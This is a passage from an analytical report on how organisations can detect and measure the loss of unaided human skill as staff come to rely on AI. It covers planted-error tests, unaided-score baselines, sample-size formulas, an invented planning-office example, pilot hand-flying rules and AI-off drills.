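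| Standards only AI-assisted work can meet | Regulations, customer agreements | Months to years | Emergency exceptions exist | None |

The signals won't appear in this order everywhere. A company might sign a long contract with no exit before anyone has lost any skill, and a company that has used AI since its founding may never have had manual procedures to remove. When irreversible losses are rare, most alarms from a single signal can be false, so several signals together are more convincing than one.

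### Less practice and fewer whole tasks

Hours of unaided practice are those in which someone does the task with the AI off or unused. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model why a firm might cut these hours early. When AI is more productive than a worker, involving the worker more lowers output immediately, while the benefit of preserving their skill comes only later. They report that AI now generates about three quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, with engineers approving it. This suggests that engineers practice writing code less, but it doesn't show how many hours of practice they still get.

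Usage logs are a better source than self-reports. In experiments reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people used AI more often than they had predicted, and after using it they became worse at judging how much time it saved.

A log is more informative if it separates requests for help from requests for a complete answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* did this with 704 people practising fractions. Some saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they asked for a complete answer and raised their odds of success on a later unaided test by about 50%. Others could earn ten points for solving a problem with little or no help, but only one if they requested the complete answer. The points had no detectable effect on their requests or their test results.

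Requests for complete answers and unaided scores changed together, which supports counting those requests as an early signal. But the feedback also prompted people to reflect on what they understood, which might have improved their scores directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in a much larger set of logs from real conversations with an AI assistant, but logs alone can't show what the users could do without it.

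Trainees may spend all their hours correcting AI drafts, so the number of whole tasks they do matters more than the number of hours. An employer could count the tasks each trainee completes from start to finish without AI. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026), an article from the consulting firm BCG, reports that Shell keeps part of this practice by requiring junior staff to frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis before they use AI. If Shell kept those first analyses, it would also have a dated record of what its junior staff could do without AI.

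The effect on the supply of experts shows up later, in the replacement ratio:

replacement ratio = people newly qualified to work unaided ÷ people able to work unaided who leave

The dam engineers in the earlier example had a ratio of one third. A ratio below 1 means the supply is shrinking, but this could be harmless if the work is shrinking too. In a small team, one late exam can also lower the ratio below 1 for a year.

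### Overconfidence and missed errors

An employer could measure overconfidence by asking people to predict their score on an unaided test, then subtracting their actual score. This gap may not give much early warning. If people keep predicting 80 as their skill fades, the gap opens only when their scores fall, and the employer could see the problem just as soon from the scores alone. The gap gives an earlier warning only if good results with AI make people more confident in their own ability before their skill fades.

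In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) concludes from existing research that AI can improve people's output while making their self-assessments less accurate. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites studies in which people who relied on a tool credited themselves with knowledge that came from it.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant study over time, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times in six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96% over that period. On the hardest of four maths problems, 48% of answers were correct, but participants' belief in their correctness was 35 percentage points higher. Each survey had only 21 to 36 participants, and there was no comparison group. Participants could use ChatGPT on the problems, so this is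 evidence of overconfidence in assisted answers, not in unaided skill.

People can also underestimate themselves. Students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) expected to get about 37% of a test right and got 51%. Their predictions were nearly the same whether or not their group had access to AI. An employer would therefore need to know how accurately staff judged their own abilities before AI arrived and watch for a change.

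Planted errors are a more useful test because they show whether people notice when the AI is wrong. The best evidence for this method comes from airport security, where software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners' detection rates for the images predicted how well they caught real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them.

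A screener had to see about 100 planted images before the score was reasonably reliable. Reliability here means the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. With 100 images it was about 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. The reliability of a longer test follows from a standard formula:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

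Here k is how many times longer the new test is. Experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. By this formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390.

If the same holds for office work, an employee who checks 20 AI drafts a day, 3% of which contain planted errors, would take about eight months to see 100 such errors. An employer could detect a decline across a team much sooner. If 60 people each see ten planted errors and catch 70% of them, the margin of error on the team's average is about four percentage points. Airport software removes each planted image after the screener responds, and an office would have to stop planted errors from reaching customers.

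In studies that plant errors in AI output, people miss many of them. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment in which 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the doctors didn't adequately address the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

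An employer also has to count how often people reject correct output, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with 12 experts judging an AI's scores for teaching videos. Given one planted error and one correct score, the experts would have been more suspicious of the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They knew the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors.

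Neither experiment tested the same people again a year later, so they don't show whether error-catching declines before other skills do. People could also catch fewer errors without having lost any skill. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that a better AI's mistakes are more convincing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that overreliance on automated output seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a redesigned screen could also change how many errors people catch. Planting equally difficult errors in each test, on the same kind of screen, would rule out some of these explanations.

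### Lower scores and slower recovery

The most direct signal compares what people can do alone today with what they could do alone before:

unaided ratio = unaided score now ÷ unaided score at the baseline

The baseline needs a date, ideally one before the AI was introduced. The unaided ratio was 0.79 (22.4% ÷ 28.4%) for the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study and 0.96 for the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial.

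A ratio is useful only if the two scores are comparable. Besides differences between the patients, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* relays two other objections to the Polish study. The first is that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The second is that neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become less skilled. A company can avoid some of these problems by using equally difficult cases in each test. It would also have to choose who takes the test, because the heaviest AI users may not volunteer to work without it, as METR found with programmers.

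Restoring skill from an unaided ratio of 0.8 might take a day's refresher or a year of retraining, and recovery times in successive AI-off drills would help show which. If the ratio is falling but recovery still takes two days, there is little urgency.

The company should also count how many people can teach the task or mark someone else's attempt at it, because it needs examiners to measure most of the other signals. How much warning this count gives depends on how long it takes to train a teacher. A shortage is less serious if another organisation can lend teachers, as the civilian maritime academy could have done for the US Navy.

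### When the alternatives disappear

Coverage compares the people an organisation has with the people it would need if the AI failed:

coverage = people able to do the task unaided ÷ people needed for basic service

If coverage is below 1, the organisation can't provide basic service without AI, even if everyone turns up. The warning therefore has to come while coverage is still well above 1. Coverage depends heavily on how the minimum is set, and a manager who counts routine work as basic service will get an alarm too early.

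An organisation can also lose the other things it needs to work by hand. It may cancel the licence for its old software, stop updating the manual or drop the budget for practice. Each saving is easy to justify while the AI works. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* argues that firms which reduce their skilled staff may keep up output while losing the capacity to recover. Inventories and budgets record these cuts, so this signal is easy to track. But it may be a false alarm if the organisation has replaced its manual backup with an independent AI system.

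Contracts are harder to judge, because a right to leave is of little use without a workable alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal authority to switch off an AI system but be unable to do so in practice for this reason. A company could test this by moving a small part of the work to another supplier or its own staff and recording how long that takes. If the trial succeeds, a restrictive contract may not matter much.

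The last signal is a standard that people can't meet without AI. Suppose AI helps hospitals find more growths, and a regulator raises the required detection rate until few doctors can reach it without AI. The higher rate may be good for patients, but if the AI failed, a hospital would have to break the rules or cancel examinations, even if its doctors were as skilled as ever. An emergency exception would solve much of the problem. Customers' expectations can have the same effect as a regulator's standard.

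### Five years in a planning office

In this invented example, a city office employs 60 people to check building plans for safety. Before it buys an AI system, 48 of them can do the job alone. If the AI failed, the office would need 20 people with that ability to check urgent plans, but could manage without them for up to ten working days. Each year the office tests comparable samples of staff and estimates the figures for the whole office. The last column shows when each alarm sounds, using thresholds the office chose in advance.

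| | Before AI | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans checked per month | 600 | 750 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | Never |
| Weekly hours of unaided practice | 30 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Year 1 (below half the original) |
| Whole plans per trainee per year | 40 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Year 1 (below half the original) |
| Planted errors caught | – | 80% | 66% | 55% | 48% | 42% | Year 2 (down 10 points) |
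| Predicted minus actual test score | 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 22 | 28 | Year 3 (above 10) |
| Average unaided score | 80 | 80 | 76 | 68 | 60 | 52 | – |
| Unaided ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Year 3 (below 0.9) |
| Working days to recover in a drill | – | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 25 | Year 3 (above 5) |
| Replacement ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Year 3 (below 1 for two years) |
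| People able to teach and examine | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 | Year 4 (below 6) |
| People able to work unaided | 48 | 46 | 40 | 32 | 24 | 16 | – |
| Coverage | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Year 4 (below 1.5) |

Output doubles, so a manager who watches only the first row sees five good years. In year 4 the office also cancels its old checking software and renews the AI contract for five years with no practical way out. In year 5 the city promises builders a decision within three days, which the office can deliver only with AI. These events set off the remaining three alarms.

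If the AI failed in year 5, the loss would be practically irreversible. Only 16 people could still do the work alone, and the office needs 20 to cover the urgent plans. The others would need about 25 working days to recover their skills, but the office can wait only ten. In year 4, recovery would already have taken 15 days, but 24 people could still work alone, enough to cover the urgent plans.

The number of people able to work unaided has fallen by 32. Four left each year, or 20 in total, and 11 newcomers qualified, for a net loss of nine. The other 23 still work there but can no longer pass the test. The office could retrain those 23 fairly quickly while the AI is running, so an alarm in year 3 is early enough for them. But if a new checker takes four years to train, anyone qualifying by the end of year 5 must start by the end of year 1, and only the first two alarms come in time for that.

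Those two alarms are also the least certain. In year 1 the average unaided score was still 80, and it might have stayed there if 14 hours of practice a week had been enough. At that point the office could respond cheaply by having trainees check more whole plans themselves and retesting sooner. It could hold off on expensive retraining unless the unaided ratio fell.

### Questionnaires and other proposed measures

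Psychologists have published several questionnaires that measure dependence on AI. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) review five that mostly adapt ideas from addiction research, such as preoccupation and withdrawal. They prefer a sixth, the LLM-D12, which has separate scores for relying on a chatbot to get things done and for treating it as a companion. The first score includes an item on whether people feel less confident making decisions without the chatbot, and the second includes one on whether they share details of their private life with it.

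Questionnaires like these can reveal unwillingness to work without AI, which is part of dependence, but they are much weaker evidence of inability. Tran and colleagues recruited only people who used a chatbot almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, so an employer can't use their results to judge what is normal for a workforce. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) reports that most scales of this kind have been tried in only one institution or country.

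*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews a wider range of tests and finds no validated cutoff for use at work. Verí pools three studies with 2,765 people and estimates a correlation of 0.055 between how well people think they understand AI and how well they do on a test of it. That would explain about 0.3% of the differences in their scores, and the true correlation could be zero. All three studies came from one research programme and tested knowledge of AI, but they are a further reason not to substitute self-ratings for a test.

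Some questionnaires match people's behaviour better than others. Verí describes a 13-item scale on critical thinking during AI use. People who scored high on it judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. People with high scores on the Generative AI Dependency Scale tended to perform worse on tasks. This could be because dependence harms performance or because people who find the tasks hard depend more on AI.

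In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) suggest that hospitals set a quota of cases for clinicians to handle without AI and use the results as a baseline for detecting drift. They also suggest unannounced breaks from AI and tracking how often clinicians agree with it. Agreement could rise because the AI has improved or because doctors have stopped questioning it, and the cases done without AI would help tell these apart. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already tests its human graders regularly, so such checks are practical for at least some tasks.

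Other proposals are less specific. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes a checklist item on periodically reassessing an organisation's reliance on AI, but the item sets no threshold for concern. The forecasting firm Shaping Tomorrow's *Competence Debt* lists five early indicators, including falling performance during AI outages and more missed errors. The other three are responses to the problem, such as employers bringing back apprenticeships, and could appear because firms are worried, even if nobody has lost skill. The list is more useful for naming evidence that would count against the forecast, such as AI users keeping their unaided skills over many months.

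Ong and colleagues' quota comes closest of these proposals to measuring capability, because it compares unaided work on real cases with an earlier result. No one has yet tested whether it can warn of irreversible loss.

### Why surveys of worried executives are weak evidence

In a June 2026 BCG article, Goel and colleagues reported on a survey of 70 senior executives. Half said they were already seeing deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. The executives also cited slower development of junior staff (53%) and a decline in mentoring (33%). Only one in ten companies had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives.

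Nobody tested what the companies' employees could do without AI. Executives mostly see finished work, which can improve even as capability falls. They may also use "deskilling" to describe anything from careless editing to real loss of skill. With only seventy people, the margin of error on the "half" figure would be about 12 percentage points either way even if BCG had picked them at random. BCG sells advice on problems like this one, which is a reason to want better evidence, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

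The wording of a question can also make people more likely to agree. osna.fm's *Will AI Skills Erosion Force Businesses to Retrain Workforces?* describes a survey by the consultancy Horváth in which 74% of respondents agreed that AI tools cause employees to "unlearn independent thinking" and to trust answers without checking them. Because the statement combines two claims, an executive who had noticed only the lack of checking might have agreed with both.

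Staff surveys have similar weaknesses. BCG (2026) surveyed 11,749 workers, and 47% said they spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. This is consistent with people practising less without AI, but people are poor at estimating how much they use AI, and the survey didn't test their skills. Worry isn't a reliable guide to skill loss either, since some students did better than they expected.

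VCPost's *More Companies Looking To Slash Junior Roles in Shift Driven by AI* (2026) reports that in a survey of 415 chief executives, 43% expected to put less emphasis on entry-level hiring, up from 17% a year earlier. That could be an early sign of fewer trainees, but companies don't always carry out their plans, so a later count of trainees would be needed to confirm it.

*Is AI deskilling you?* (The News International, 2026) reports that David Martin, who co-wrote the BCG article, suggests people take a week off from AI every quarter to prove they can still do their jobs. The BCG article describes an Indian bank that already holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month. If employers recorded how well people did comparable tasks in each of these periods, survey firms could ask for the results instead of asking executives whether they were worried.

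## How to build monitoring while recovery is still possible

People can change a technology most easily when they know least about its effects, a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) quotes his warning that by the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee how much they would pollute the air. By the time everyone could see the pollution, too much else depended on cars to change them easily.

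A company that waits until it has used AI for five years to test its staff's skills also loses its baseline, because it can't test them as they were before. Suppose a team would have scored 80 at the start, but the company first tests it when the score has fallen to 72. If the score later falls to 68, the company will measure a loss of about 6%, when the real loss is 15%.

Many organisations have already missed the best time to record a baseline, but they may be able to reconstruct part of it. A company could take a random sample of files that staff completed before it adopted AI, remove the dates, and mix them with recent unaided work. Examiners would then mark both without knowing which is which. This works only if the files show enough of the work and the rules haven't changed much. A company could also test a branch that has yet to adopt AI, though its staff may differ in other ways.

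Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Croy objects that this is hard to do. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, or known whether the harm would justify that cost.

That objection is weaker for skill loss. Bainbridge described the danger in 1983, and a company can estimate what a day of unaided work costs. Croy also points out that the effects of electric cars were much easier to predict in 1990 than those of petrol cars in 1908, because people had decades of experience with cars. Experience with autopilots and accounting software can similarly help predict the effects of AI. But Croy is right that no organisation has the resources to monitor everything, so each has to choose what to monitor.

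### Choosing what has to survive

An organisation could start by listing the functions it must be able to perform without AI. These are functions whose interruption would do serious harm and which no independent system or outside firm could take over. It might also include functions where staff must be able to judge the AI's work during normal operation.

The insurance company in the earlier example might list paying for urgent operations, paying for ordinary car repairs and writing marketing letters. It then decides how long an interruption it can tolerate in each, say two days for the operations and four weeks for the repairs. The letters can wait indefinitely, so the company needn't monitor anyone's ability to write them.

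The company also has to decide how much of each service to maintain. If 200 claims a day are urgent, 15 assessors settling 14 each could handle them, so the company doesn't need all 58 of its assessors to stay in practice. This makes the plan much cheaper.

Managers should set these limits before they see any test results, because a bad result would give them a reason to decide that customers can wait longer. They should also consult customers, who bear most of the harm when a payment for an operation is late.

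### Recording a baseline and testing samples

A baseline is easy to collect before the AI is introduced, because staff are already working without it. The company only needs to save a random sample of cases, record how long each one took, and have someone mark them. The sample should cover enough time to include unusual and difficult cases. A baseline from one quiet week's claims would make later scores look worse than they are.

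After the company adopts the AI, it chooses staff and cases at random for each round of tests. It switches off the AI but leaves people their manuals, calculators and colleagues, since those would probably still be available in a real failure. The pilot runs for the Trio experiment showed that someone has to supervise the tests. The company should also record who declines to take part.

Each round should test different people. To check whether the cases have become harder, examiners could include a few of the same cases in every round and keep them secret. If scores fall on the new cases but not on the repeated ones, the new cases are probably harder.

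### How many cases a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real decline. When each case is either a success or a failure, a standard formula gives the number needed in each period:

cases = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the success rate before and p₂ the rate afterwards. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting the decline if it is real, at 80%.

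With this formula, detecting the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, takes about 820 unaided cases in each period. The study had slightly too few, with 795 before and 648 after. The number needed rises steeply as the decline gets smaller, from about 190 cases per period for a fall twice as large as the study's (to 16.4%) to about 3,400 for one half as large (to 25.4%).

The formula also assumes that every case is independent, which is wrong if some workers are consistently better than others. Fifty cases from one doctor then tell us less about doctors in general than one case from each of 50 doctors. The usual correction is to multiply the number of cases by a design effect:

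design effect = 1 + (cases per worker − 1) × ρ

Rho (ρ) is the share of the variation that comes from differences between workers, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.02 and each worker does 40 cases, the design effect is 1.78, so the test needs about 1,460 cases from 37 workers instead of 820 cases from 21. With only 20 workers, each would have to do about 225 cases, or 4,500 in total. Testing more people therefore takes far fewer cases than testing the same people for longer. Testing the same workers in both periods would reduce the number of cases needed, but the first test could help them on the second.

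Many organisations are too small for this. A clinic that does 30 unaided cases a month would take more than two years to reach 820, by which time its doctors might have lost far more skill. It could pool its results with similar clinics, or use a more detailed score than success or failure. If unaided scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 100 people in each period, each tested once, are enough to detect a fall of four points.

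Testing many functions also produces false alarms. A company that tests 20 functions a year at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one apparent change by chance alone. This is another reason to repeat a test before paying for an expensive response.

### Timing recovery

Some of the tested staff could stay off AI until they reach an acceptable standard. The key measure is the time until enough people are ready, which may be much shorter than the average recovery time. The insurance company needs 15 of its 58 assessors for urgent claims. If just over a quarter of a random sample reach the standard within two days, the company can probably meet its limit, even if the typical assessor needs a week.

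A small sample would make this estimate rough. If the company times 20 people and six are ready by the second day, the true share could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%. The company could keep more people in practice to be safe, or run a larger drill if the result is close to the limit.

### Deciding in advance what each result triggers

A warning is easy to explain away while AI is raising output. To prevent this, the company can write down how it will respond to a warning, and set aside the money, before the first test. The table shows one possible plan for urgent claims. The plan is untested, and its thresholds are invented.

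| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Scores steady, and enough staff ready within a day | Test again next year |
| Unaided score more than 10% below the baseline | Repeat the test within two months, with different staff and cases |
| A second score more than 10% below the baseline | Double the hours of unaided practice, starting with trainees |
| Enough staff ready only on the second day | Retrain 15 assessors within three months |
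| Too few staff ready after two days | Arrange outside cover now, and stop removing manual procedures |

Someone whose pay doesn't depend on output should decide whether a result has reached a threshold. The company could also learn which responses work. If six teams need more practice but it can help only three at first, it could choose those three at random and compare them with the others a few months later.

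### What airlines have learned from testing pilots

Airlines already test pilots without some of their automation. Since 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to train in flying departures and arrivals by hand, and examiners to test them on it. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, also encourages airlines to let pilots practise during regular service by occasionally flying whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps whole flights. Captains decide when this is safe, based on the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

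The alert advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The same caution applies to Ong and colleagues' proposal that hospitals set a quota of cases without AI. A quota guarantees some practice, but nobody knows how much is enough. A hospital could treat its first quota as an experiment, giving groups different amounts of practice and comparing their unaided results.

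A regulator can do a poor job of tracking how often people practise a skill. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2016), an audit published before the new rules took effect, found that the FAA did not know how often airline pilots flew by hand. Officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this figure. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed their own autopilot use, and two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged it allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its pilots rarely if ever flew.

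RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an air safety group for the Americas, reports flight data from three large airlines showing that pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. An employer with good AI logs could probably measure unaided practice in a similar way, without asking anyone to fill in a form.

Tests can miss the skill they are meant to measure. One pilot who examined colleagues for the FAA told auditors that most of them switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during a graded check, to avoid mistakes. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a set of non-binding recommendations, warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It recommends adding surprises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual guidance or automatic thrust.

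An experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams supports this advice. They gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in a simulator, according to the press summary *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar forms. A company that runs the same AI-off drill every spring could likewise see excellent scores from staff who would not know what to do in a real failure.

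Time since last practice is not a good substitute for a test. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pilots with recent flying experience, eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight away for one to two years. Knowledge of how the automated systems work seemed especially likely to fade, as did skill in gathering information, combining it and making estimates, but time away did not fully explain the losses. The groups were small, so the findings are tentative, but they suggest testing how people work out what is going on as well as how well they carry out a procedure.

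Aviation therefore provides good evidence that regular unaided tests are practical, but weaker evidence that they preserve skill. The 30 airline pilots who fell below the certificate standard in the Flight Safety Foundation's account were presumably also taking regular checks. Fatal accidents have become rarer, but RASG-PA credits new cockpit technology for that. The FAA later planned to collect 324 responses on what airlines had done about the 2017 alert, through its *SAFO Survey for Training*. Such a survey could show whether airlines changed their policies, but not whether pilots flew better. To find that out, researchers would need to compare pilots assigned different amounts of practice.

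### Hospitals, power grids and banks

Many hospitals rehearse working on paper in case their computers fail. Ireland's health service had to do so in May 2021, when a ransomware attack led it to shut down its computer systems across the country. Many patients lost appointments, and the service took about four months to restore nearly all its systems. A hospital planning for the loss of AI should therefore consider an interruption of months as well as one of hours.

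Paper drills test only part of what a hospital would need. Staff can practise writing down a scan result by hand without practising how to read the scan. If AI normally reads the scan first, the drill would also have to include reading it without AI.

Power companies can't black out a city for practice, so they rehearse a restart in simulators and separately test the generators that can start without outside power. North American reliability standards require companies to test each of those generators at least once every three years. After a blackout across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, operators restored power to nearly everyone by the next morning, but we can't tell how much exercises helped. Testing parts separately is still useful where a full AI-off drill would be too dangerous.

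Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions, and to test and review those plans. But a bank could meet this requirement with a plan to move its work to another AI supplier, and testing that plan would not show whether staff could do the work themselves.

### What rules on AI ask for

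Rules on human oversight of AI usually concern how well people work with it. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't require them to measure what those people can do without the system. A hospital could test its doctors with the system off, but it might instead rely on a course about the software.

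*Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026) sets out the British Society of Echocardiography's position on using AI in heart ultrasound. The society recognises a risk of deskilling and recommends education in data, AI models and quality assurance. Patients it consulted were worried about whether staff would stay competent if the AI was wrong or unavailable. Training in how AI works might help staff spot a wrong answer, but it wouldn't keep them in practice at measuring a heart by hand. The society could address the patients' worry more directly by asking departments to measure a random sample of scans without AI each year.

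### National surveys as a baseline

A country that wants to track the skills of its whole population already has some baselines. PISA has tested pupils since 2000. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. Its latest round ran in 2022 and 2023, when few people had used chatbots for long, so it gives a good picture of adults' skills just before AI became common.

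These surveys would be slow to reveal a decline, since PIAAC's last two rounds were about a decade apart. Literacy had already fallen in several countries between those rounds, so a further fall in the next one would not be enough to show that AI was the cause. Researchers would have to compare people who rely on AI to different degrees, and even then the heavy users might have started out with weaker skills.

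National surveys are also of little use for tracking particular professions. If one adult in 200 is a doctor, a survey of 5,000 people will include about 25 doctors, and it won't test whether they can diagnose a patient, so professions need their own tests. Governments could still add short unaided tasks on writing and checking information to the national surveys, and repeat them every two years with a smaller sample.

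### Worse service during a drill

An AI-off drill makes work slower and sometimes worse. The insurance company's staff would need about 23 person-days to settle 820 claims with AI, and about 59 without it, at 14 claims a day. The drill adds around 35 person-days, or 0.3% of the yearly working time of 58 assessors. If an examiner needs 20 minutes to mark each claim, marking adds another 34. Most companies could spare the time for one or two critical functions, but not for everything they do.

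The harm to patients is a stronger objection. If AI helps doctors find growths in an extra five of every 100 patients, 820 colonoscopies without it would leave about 41 people with growths that the AI would have helped to find. A hospital would need a very good reason to accept that harm deliberately, especially if it doesn't know whether the AI will ever fail for long.

For many tasks, organizations can measure unaided skill by having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. A radiologist, for example, reads the scan and records a conclusion, then looks at what the AI found and corrects any mistake. The hospital gets an unaided result, and the patient still benefits from the AI. The same method works for claims and contracts, though it takes some extra time.

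Testing doctors without AI is harder with colonoscopy, because the doctor has to find the growth while the camera is inside the patient. A colleague could watch the AI's output and point out a missed growth before the doctor moves on. But doctors who know someone will catch their mistakes may look less carefully, so their scores could understate what they can do alone. Others may try harder because they know they are being tested.

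Testing people on old cases with known answers is safer still, and examiners can include emergencies too rare to wait for. Simulators do the same for physical tasks. As Bainbridge pointed out, neither method can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. They also don't show whether paper forms are available or how long queues get. An organisation could therefore do most of its testing on old cases and on real ones where people answer before the AI does. It could also hold a few short, full drills at quiet times to check staffing and procedures.

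### Staff who fear being graded

People have good reason to worry about a test that could show they have become worse at their jobs. Their employer may have told them to use AI, and might now use a low score to justify replacing them. Pilots who switched on the autopilot during graded checks were responding to similar pressure, so their examiners learned less.

Managers can estimate how a team is doing without knowing individual scores. An outside examiner could report only the team's average and spread, and give each person their own result privately. Aviation has some experience with this kind of arrangement through American airlines' voluntary programmes, in which employees report safety problems, generally without punishment for honest mistakes. The FAA recommends using data from these programmes to check policies on hand-flying.

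Confidentiality needs a limit. If an examiner finds that a surgeon is no longer safe to operate without AI, protecting patients matters more than the surgeon's privacy. The hospital could agree on a minimum standard with staff beforehand. Anyone below it would get paid time to retrain, and a colleague would cover any work they might have to do unaided in the meantime. Some staff will still distrust the promise, particularly in a company that has just cut jobs.

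### Firms that hide the results

A company that publishes a poor result may lose customers to a rival that never ran the test. It also has to pay for retraining, while much of the benefit may go to customers or to the rest of the profession. Companies left to themselves therefore have good reasons to test too little, choose easy cases or keep quiet about what they find.

A regulator could reduce these incentives by requiring every firm in an industry to run the same test and report the results confidentially. It would choose the dates, staff and cases itself, and publish only industry totals. Firms would face penalties for failing to test or for falsifying results, but not for a low score that they reported honestly and were working to improve. But customers couldn't tell which firms to avoid. For services such as hospitals and payments, the regulator might have to step in, or warn the public,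 when a firm repeatedly fails to show that it can recover within its limit.
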